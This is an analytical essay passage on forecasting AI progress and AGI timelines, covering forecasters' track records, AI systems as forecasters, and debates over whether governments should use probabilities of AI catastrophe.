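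Many forecasters defer only partly to experts. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The remaining 25%, for later dates or never, comes partly from general doubt and partly from a wish to leave room for informed people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology. Suppose the author's own reasoning gave that outcome only a 5% chance and those people gave it 80%. Reaching 25% would then mean giving their view about 27% of the weight. Writing out the calculation lets a reader challenge the 27% directly.

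Deferring to other forecasters can also remove information from the pooled estimate. Suppose four people say 2% and a fifth, who has seen something the others haven't, says 40%. The arithmetic mean is 9.6%. If the fifth person instead defers to the group and reports 9.6%, the mean falls to 3.5%, and most of the new information is lost. Forecasters can avoid this by recording their own estimate before adjusting it for other people's views. Surveys should collect and pool the unadjusted estimates, while anyone making a decision should use their adjusted one.

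## Checking forecasters' records on AI

Giving more weight to reliable forecasters requires a record of their accuracy. Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2045, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still listed the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. But many forecasts about smaller steps in AI can now be checked. Since 2022 most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, though decades ago many overestimated it.

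### Early predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the person had given a range. The predictions commonly differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, which was the case for 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern of waiting times as the rest.

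The paper concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, but this rested on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column thought to mark experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong recounted using people's fields, the groups differed. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions put strong AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

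The 15 failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Until AGI arrives, a prediction can be proved wrong only if its date passes, and by 2012 that could have happened only to predictions that AGI would arrive fairly soon after they were made. It could even be reasonable to believe, as the old joke has it, that AI is always twenty years away. Someone who gives AGI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always have a median forecast of 20 years, and would give a one-in-eight chance to sixty years passing without it.

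Published predictions also over-represent people with something exciting to announce. A rough comparison in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* found that surveys gave dates up to 23 years later than public statements by similar people. In 1973, Donald Michie surveyed experts on when machines would reach adult-level intelligence. Their most common answer was "more than 50 years", which MIRI, an AI safety research institute, considers a fairly good forecast.

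### The tournament questions that have resolved

The 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament gives better evidence, because its forecasters put probabilities on precisely worded events. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities the forecasters had given to four AI results that later occurred (from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*).

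| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

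The experts expected faster progress in both fields than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore come partly from a tendency to expect fast technological progress, as well as from knowledge of AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did no better than extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecast of no change would have failed badly on AI test scores. Extending the trend is the more useful rule for AI,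 and a forecaster who departs from it should have a reason.

### The record to late 2026

Forecasters who started later and had more recent evidence still underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares outcomes with forecasts by members of LEAP, the expert panel whose AGI forecasts appeared earlier in this report. Todd is a member and includes his own misses. The table combines his figures with the panel's published medians.

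| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 (experts) | 33% by about the start of 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours (experts) and 3.5 hours (superforecasters) by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
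| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Some of these results are noisier than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the 33% on programming came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three, so the advance was smaller than the scores suggest.

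The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April, and it had doubled before the survey closed three weeks later.

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected that around 2054 AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of these problems by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

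Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. In September, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict.

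Forecasts were inaccurate even when forecasters had very recent information. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

### What forecasters got right, and who was too bold

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reported in April that economists remained largely sceptical of claims that AI was already destroying jobs. Many blamed high interest rates for rising unemployment among graduates. The forecasters deserve limited credit, because nearly everyone made the same forecast and predicting no change would have done just as well. They disagree mainly about later years. In some of the experts' scenarios for 2030, growth reaches levels not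 seen since the Second World War.

The heads of AI companies made most of the forecasts that were too bold. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had graded five well-known predictions by September. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 Olympiad came true. The site counted the other four as misses, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for the attention they drew are a poor sample, and grading by deadline treats a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never does. Todd judges the company leaders less harshly, arguing that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty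 well.

The AI 2027 scenario has also held up better than its critics expected. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario, so a development it placed a year ahead would have taken 13 to 17 months. Revenue grew faster than the scenario assumed. The largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues note in *AI 2027* (2025) that 2027 was their most likely year, not their median, so falling slightly behind the scenario doesn't mean they were too optimistic overall.

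A list of missed forecasts compiled before their deadline will contain too many that predicted too little progress. A forecast of 32% by December has failed once AI reaches 94% in September, but if AI were stuck at 20%, the forecast couldn't be counted as a miss until the year ended. Todd published his list in October, when his boldest forecast, $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, was still open. The timing can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it may make the record look more one-sided than it will in January.

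### Low probabilities can be overconfident

Giving AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold means being 97.7% sure that it won't, even if the low number sounds cautious. The logarithmic score gives both statements the same penalty, 3.8, if AI does win. Someone who calls every AI milestone very unlikely is making a series of confident forecasts, and many such forecasts have proved wrong in the last few years.

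Forecasters who give late dates can be overconfident too. To judge whether the researchers who gave a 2054 median for a major mathematical result were overconfident, we also need to know how wide their ranges were, because half of the probability lies before a median. As a rough substitute, we can use the spread that the typical respondent to the previous survey gave for high-level machine intelligence, a standard deviation of 0.90 on the logarithmic scale.

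1. In December 2024, 2054 was about 29 years away. The Navier–Stokes solution took about 1.75 years.
2. The difference on the logarithmic scale is ln(29/1.75), or 2.8, which is 3.1 standard deviations.
3. Under a lognormal distribution, the chance of a result that early is about one in 1,000.
4. Doubling the width of the distribution, the default correction for overprecision, raises the chance to about 6%.

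The wider range would have prevented the worst of the error, but the outcome would still have looked unlikely because the centre of the forecast was also wrong.

### Several misses with one cause

If the tournament's four AI results were independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. The results would then favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one.

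But all four results depended on how capable language models became. If they depended on nothing else, and AI good enough for Olympiad gold was certain to reach the other three scores as well, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold. The superforecasters put that at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%, so the odds in the experts' favour would drop to less than four to one. The true odds lie between these extremes, probably much nearer the lower one.

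The later misses overlap in the same way. FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium Problems all test mathematics, and Todd attributes many of his errors to one judgement. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon fit this explanation. Growth from 1.5 hours in late April to about 3.45 hours at the end of December is 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months, which is close to the average since 2019. A doubling time of 4.5 months, the starting assumption in the AI 2027 model, would have given 5.5 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October that seemed on track. Revenue is more independent evidence than another test score, because it depends on whether customers find the systems worth paying for.

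Forecasting researchers disagree about what went wrong. Some told Astral Codex Ten that the errors may need no special explanation, because even good forecasters miss sometimes and a single burst of progress could have made many related forecasts wrong at once. In that case, future errors should be smaller. Others suspect that the forecasters' usual reliance on base rates was the problem. In AI, people who reasoned from one big idea, such as scaling laws (regular relationships between training computation and performance), may have done better.

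The persistence of the errors slightly favours the second explanation, because an isolated surprise should stop causing errors once forecasters have had time to learn from it. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in September 2025 that forecasters had underestimated AI on three benchmarks. LEAP's members underestimated it again that December and the following spring, and forecasters made their 5% forecast for the Millennium Problems after that.

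### Shifting a forecast as well as widening it

Widening a range is the right correction for forecasters such as the economists, who missed in both directions. When nearly all the errors go one way, the forecaster should also move the centre of the range. The tournament's results allow a rough estimate of how far to move it.

1. Treat each percentage in the table of four results as the chance of at least that much progress. On a normal distribution, the superforecasters' 9.3% for MATH puts the outcome 1.32 standard deviations above their median. The other three outcomes were 1.46, 0.84 and 2.00 above it, for an average of 1.40. The experts' average was 0.75.
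2. Allow for luck. Suppose we thought beforehand that the group's bias could easily be one standard deviation in either direction, about as large as the random error in a single forecast. After n independent results, the best estimate of the bias is n/(n + 1) times the average error.
3. Allow for the shared cause. If the four errors have a correlation of 0.8, they are worth only 1.2 independent results. The estimated bias is then 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 1.12 if the errors were independent.
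4. Add the bias to the next forecast. A 10% chance corresponds to −1.28 standard deviations, and −1.28 + 0.76 is −0.52, or 30%.

The table applies this shift, with and without doubling the width, to a forecast that AI will reach some level of performance by a given date.

| Correction | A stated 10% becomes | A stated 50% becomes | A stated 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the width | 26% | 50% | 74% |
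| Shift by 0.76 | 30% | 78% | 98% |
| Shift, then double the width | 40% | 65% | 85% |

Shifting alone turns 90% into 98%, which is a lot of confidence to base on four closely related results. The combined correction seems safer. It should be smaller for experts, whose errors were about half as large, and for people who have already adjusted. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected his main mistakes at the end of 2025, so applying the full shift to his later ones would correct the same mistakes twice.

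The shift makes sense only for questions like those that produced it. It would have worsened forecasts of hydrogen prices, carbon capture and AI's effect on employment. For an AGI timeline, the record supports earlier dates for the parts that concern AI's abilities on well-defined tasks. It gives much less reason to change the dates for the parts that concern adoption, regulation or physical work, and no direct reason to change the estimated chance that AGI would be harmful.

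According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier in the 2024 survey. Forecasters who expect to hold an earlier date next year should adopt it now, since they evidently believe the evidence points that way. But two revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of a continuing bias, because chance alone would produce them half the time.

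### Does skill carry over to decades?

The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would help show whose long-run risk estimates to trust. The correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, meaning that the more accurate forecasters didn't tend towards either high or low estimates. This doesn't show that skill fails to carry over to long-run questions, since nobody knows the right answers for 2100.

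Even that result is imprecise. With 169 participants, a correlation of up to about 0.15 can easily arise by chance, and scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill. If skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.27 would appear as 0.15. Questions due in 2030 will add evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

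Accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks doesn't favor one view of AGI either. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much they matter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later, who did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant margin.

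Very few studies have checked probability forecasts made decades ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 of events up to 25 years away. Forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, that particular borders would change.

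| Topic | Specialists' average Brier score | Others' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists beat a rule that always predicted the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. They and the other forecasters were similarly well calibrated, but the specialists were better at telling likely nuclear powers from unlikely ones. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over other forecasters, although both groups beat the rule. As forecasts extended further ahead, errors also grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

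*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, suggests that expertise helps more with nuclear weapons because the subject is so technical. AI is technical too, which might help explain why AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters did.

These results show that forecasting 25 years ahead is sometimes possible, but they don't establish much more. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the nuclear results depend on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Those subjects also had precedents that AGI lacks, such as known weapons programmes and old territorial disputes.

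Their nuclear-war forecasts show that a good record can hide a weakness. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, while the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the specialists' logarithmic score would have been worse, at 3.21 against 2.63. Tetlock and colleagues warn that sudden shocks will discredit top forecasters who were more dismissive of the danger than everyone else. The Olympiad result discredited the superforecasters in this way on a small scale.

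Luke Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from older long-range forecasts. For Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he looked for studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead. Most of the forecasts had no probabilities attached, many were too vague to check, and there was usually no simple rule to compare them with. For example, a 1964 forecast that automation would produce "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is too vague to judge. In Tetlock's earlier data, expert accuracy fell towards chance, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from the popular claim that it falls to chance after five years, and he cautions against that claim.

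### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, according to Astral Codex Ten. They improved very quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives results from the forecasting site Metaculus, where a team of the best AI forecasters trailed a team of professionals by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024, then by 9, 18 and 20 in the next three quarters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the best AI forecasters had probably caught up with skilled people on ForecastBench, its ongoing test. Anyone extending the Metaculus trend would have expected the gap to stay wide or grow.

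Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes much of this success to speed. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour and look up a base rate for almost every part of a question. The newsletter also reports that the systems sometimes misapply probability or give too much weight to their own reasoning, and it compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. Some other claims that AI systems match superforecasters rest on questions whose outcomes were already known, which is weaker evidence because a system may have learned the answer during training.

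AI forecasters that do well on ordinary questions have not done as well on questions about AI itself. They shared the 5% estimate that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, only months before AI solved one. Researchers told Astral Codex Ten that prompting a system to assume rapid AI progress doesn't fix this, because the system just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow from that progress.

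The researchers still rated AI systems below top superforecasters on questions of the form "if governments do X, how likely is Y?", which often come up in policy. Nobody has yet tested the systems on forecasts decades ahead. One proposal is to train a model on data that excludes recent events and test how well it predicts them, which would provide decades of outcomes without waiting for them to happen. This would still test the model only on kinds of events that have already happened.

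For now, AI forecasters are most useful for the parts of a timeline that resemble questions they have already forecast well, such as whether a power station will open on schedule. Agreement among them about the date of AGI adds little evidence, because they were trained on much of the same text. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, ten of them provide about as much information as 1.1 independent forecasters.

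## Deciding whether to state a number, and in what form

Forecasters' records provide little evidence about the accuracy of their long-run estimates of AI risk, so a probability of extinction still rests mostly on judgement. Some critics think governments should ignore such numbers. Others would accept a different form, such as a range, or would prefer scenarios without probabilities.

### The case against extinction probabilities

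The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) open *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* by pointing out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction, deduction or subjective judgement.

Induction means reasoning from past cases, as car insurers do. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they use for comparison, but that is accurate enough for their business. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can learn nothing from these about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

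Deduction, or working out a probability from a theory, partly works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some models are based on the assumption that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that is much less certain than the physics of asteroids and has no bearing on loss of control.

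That leaves subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no reason to trust a tournament forecaster's guess over anyone else's. They also think that allowing for model uncertainty doesn't help, because a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, so the final figure is still a guess.

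They are right that no existing method gives a precise figure, as the thousandfold gap between reference classes shows. But they accept that AI differs from car accidents only in degree, and they do not object in principle to giving a one-off event a probability. They object to basing public policy on these particular estimates, so whether their objection succeeds depends partly on what governments would use instead.

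### How many forecasts would expose an overestimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record can make up for an estimate the forecaster can't fully explain. They argue that a good record on elections wouldn't make anyone believe a forecast about aliens, and that even a very long record can fail to show that someone overestimates rare events.

In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, forecast different sets of events, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but each would need to make something like a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

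1. F and G behave differently only when the true probability is below 1%, which is the case for 1% of events.
2. Even then, G is wrong by less than one percentage point. If ε is G's minimum forecast, F's average advantage over all events is about ε²/4 on the logarithmic score and ε³/3 on the Brier score. When ε is 1%, these are 0.000025 and 0.0000003.
3. Luck matters far more. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average of N scores typically differs from its expected value by √(0.1/N).
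4. F's advantage has to be larger than this error to show up reliably. That requires N to be roughly 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or 10⁸ and 10¹².

(These are rough orders of magnitude. Including the constants gives about two billion and two trillion.)

The numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. In most tournaments everyone answers the same questions, so luck affects F and G equally wherever their forecasts agree. Roughly 100,000 shared questions would be enough under either score, or roughly 1,000 if the organisers asked only about events with a true probability below 1%.

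It is even easier to detect the error when a forecaster gives 1% to events that almost never happen. The table shows how many independent events in a row must fail to happen before the stated probability looks too high, using the exact version of the rule of three in reverse.

| Stated probability | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

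The thought experiment therefore matters most in disputes about very small risks, such as whether the chance of extinction is 1% or one in a million. It gives no reason to doubt that records can expose people who habitually say 10% or 50% when they should say much less. But the objection about elections and aliens applies to estimates of any size, because all the forecasts in the record would be about something other than the risk being estimated.

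Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so anyone unsure of a small risk has a reason to choose a number near the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in ten. The median is 0.01%, but stating the average, 3.3%, gives the best expected score. This is less of a problem than it seems, because 3.3% is the probability those beliefs imply, and someone betting on the event should use it.

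### What happens when nobody gives a number

Forecasters who avoid numbers usually use words, which people interpret differently. Mellers and colleagues give the example of the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. When President Kennedy asked his joint chiefs of staff about the plan, they put its chance of success at about 30% but reported to him that it had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy apparently took it to mean something better.

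Using words instead of numbers also loses information. When researchers rounded forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's tournament to seven categories, like those US intelligence agencies use, superforecasters' average Brier scores became 6% to 10% worse, depending on how the researchers drew the categories. Untrained individuals' scores worsened by only about 0.5%. The superforecasters' fine distinctions evidently made their forecasts more accurate on those short-run political questions. No such test exists for extinction, and there is little reason to think anyone can distinguish a 3% chance of it from a 4% chance. But a word like "remote" could mean one in ten or one in a million, and that difference matters a great deal.

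Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. A critic of the essay who works for the forecasting site Metaculus imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, and gives such an attack a 1% chance. The last two numbers imply that the chance of extinction is at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated estimate, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. Nobody could have noticed this inconsistency if the person had said "extremely unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

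A decision still relies on some estimate of probability even if nobody states a number. If a government declines to spend $60 billion to prevent a $1 trillion disaster, and is certain the measure would work, it is acting as though the chance of the disaster is below 6%. That 6% is only an upper limit, and the government may have other reasons for declining, such as doubting that the measure would work. Still, the measure's opponents rely on beliefs about the size of the risk or the measure's effects, just as its supporters do.

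A commenter on the essay made the related point that uncertainty counts against confidence in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. It is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They promise to argue for it in a later essay, but their case against probabilities doesn't support it, because the lack of a reference class undermines a confident estimate of 0.01% as much as one of 10%.

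Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is mainly political. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricted the open release of AI models would impose a large loss on the people and companies who benefit from them, and would owe them an explanation. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside possible reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, partly because nobody is using low estimates to justify restrictions. They don't object to companies or academics using the forecasts.

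This explains why they treat high and low estimates differently, but it is a claim about what governments may do and gives no reason to think the risk is small. The principle is also hard to apply when inaction could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Another commenter observed that if a spaceship of giant aliens landed, nobody could estimate the danger, but people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the public until it understood them better. The principle is more convincing against expensive restrictions than against cheap measures such as testing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

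### Can a one-off event have a probability?

A deeper objection is that some events have no numerical probability at all. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can quantify, from uncertainty, which they can't. In the same year John Maynard Keynes argued in his treatise that we can't measure every probability, or even always say which of two is larger (both claims are quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*). In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), Keynes wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention.

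The usual reply is that a person's probability can be inferred from their choices. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, ask the reader to imagine choosing between winning a prize if a certain foreign leader loses power this year and winning it if someone draws a red marble from an urn with 30 red and 70 black ones. Anyone who prefers the urn must think the leader's chance of falling is at most 30%. An experimenter could find a person's probability for even a one-time event like this by changing the mix of marbles until the person has no preference.

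This shows that people can produce a probability for AGI or extinction, but not that the probability is very informative. The philosopher Mark Kaplan objects that someone forced to choose a number may say 0.8 without any reason to prefer it to 0.7. Keynes thought that the need to act makes people behave as if they had calculated the probabilities. Both sides agree that decisions have to be made, but they disagree about whether the resulting number describes a belief or just a choice.

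### One number, and how far it might move

In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him different probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, most said about 80%, the deputy director of intelligence said 60%, and some said 30% or 40%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about 50%.

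Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the advisers should have combined their estimates into one. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible and rest on the same evidence, the probability to act on is their average, 69%. Anyone who reaches a different number is giving some estimates more weight than others and should say so. On this view, a range with no further information is equivalent to its midpoint, so "between 40% and 80%" leads to the same bet as "60%".

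Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that a single number doesn't show how firm the estimate is. Intelligence analysts usually express this as low, medium or high confidence, but a president can't do much with those labels. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend stating how far the estimate might move if the government waited for more information, which they call its responsiveness. They compare several situations in which analysts put the chance that bin Laden is there at 70%. In one, analysts have exhausted their sources, and in a month they are equally likely to say 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, there is a 35% chance of learning that he is definitely there, a 15% chance of learning that he definitely isn't, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. The possible future estimates average 70% in both cases, as they must unless the analysts already expect to revise in one direction. Waiting is worth much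 more in the second situation, though it also gives bin Laden more time to notice that someone is watching him.

Estimates of extinction from AI seem only slightly responsive, since the participants in the adversarial collaboration expected the answer to even one of their best questions for 2030 to barely narrow their disagreement. A government that shared their views would gain little by delaying a decision until that question resolved. AI timelines seem much more responsive, since some forecasters' medians moved by years over a few months in 2026.

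### A set of probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians think a single number leaves out too much, so they represent uncertain belief with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The choice is clear if every member prefers the same option, but if they disagree, the evidence may not determine what to do. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that declining to choose a number can be a clear-headed judgement that the evidence doesn't justify one. The economist Manski similarly urges policy analysts to report intervals when their data can't support point predictions.

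The usual illustration is an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. A set of distributions in which blue's probability ranges from zero to two-thirds can explain both as a preference for known odds. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this preference as a fallacy, while defenders of using such sets think it can be rational.

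A range of probabilities has to exclude something to be useful. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for some disaster run from 0.1% to 10%, and new evidence multiplies the odds by ten across the whole range. The range becomes 1% to 53%. But a forecaster who started with a range of 0 to 100% would still have that range after this or any similar evidence. Someone who claims complete ignorance about AI risk therefore can't learn anything about it from such evidence, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

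Sets of probabilities also cause trouble when decisions come one after another. The philosopher Adam Elga considered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But someone whose probability of heads runs from 0 to 100% may refuse each bet, since either could have a negative expected value, and so miss the guaranteed $5. Some decision rules forbid refusing both, though they have odd consequences elsewhere. Other philosophers accept that refusing both can be reasonable.

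For forecasts about AI, publishing a set of figures is a good way to show disagreement when no one knows how to weigh them, as when they come from rival reference classes. A forecaster who has a view about the weights should also publish the weighted average, because leaving it out would withhold information.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments spend less effort debating exact probabilities and more preparing for a range of futures. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like the one on September 11, 2001, without first agreeing how likely either is. They look for plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and catch the government unprepared. The RAND report suggests treating AGI the same way, with plans that include its early arrival.

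Sarma and colleagues separate measures that make sense on any timeline, such as building the expertise to test AI systems, from those that depend on a particular one. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if AGI will come soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it won't. They also want governments to name observations that should make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, or largely automating more than half of AI research. They warn against treating these as automatic triggers, since AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy.

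Scenarios can reveal options that a debate about percentages would miss. But planners still have to judge which scenarios are plausible, and that requires judging probability. Governments write plans for pandemics and not for alien invasions because they think pandemics are more likely. A list of scenarios is also little help in deciding how to divide a budget between them. The report acknowledges a related danger that people could justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

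Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to give conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a disaster with and without a particular policy. A single figure can mislead because it depends on how people are expected to respond. If everyone expects governments to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the estimated chance of an impact will be close to zero, but that is not a reason to cancel the deflection programme.

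### When the form changes the choice

Suppose a government is considering a restriction on one kind of AI system. The restriction would cost $60 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would otherwise cost $1 trillion if it happened. (The example avoids extinction because people disagree about how to value it. Some treat the loss as so vast that even a minute probability would outweigh everything else, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager.)

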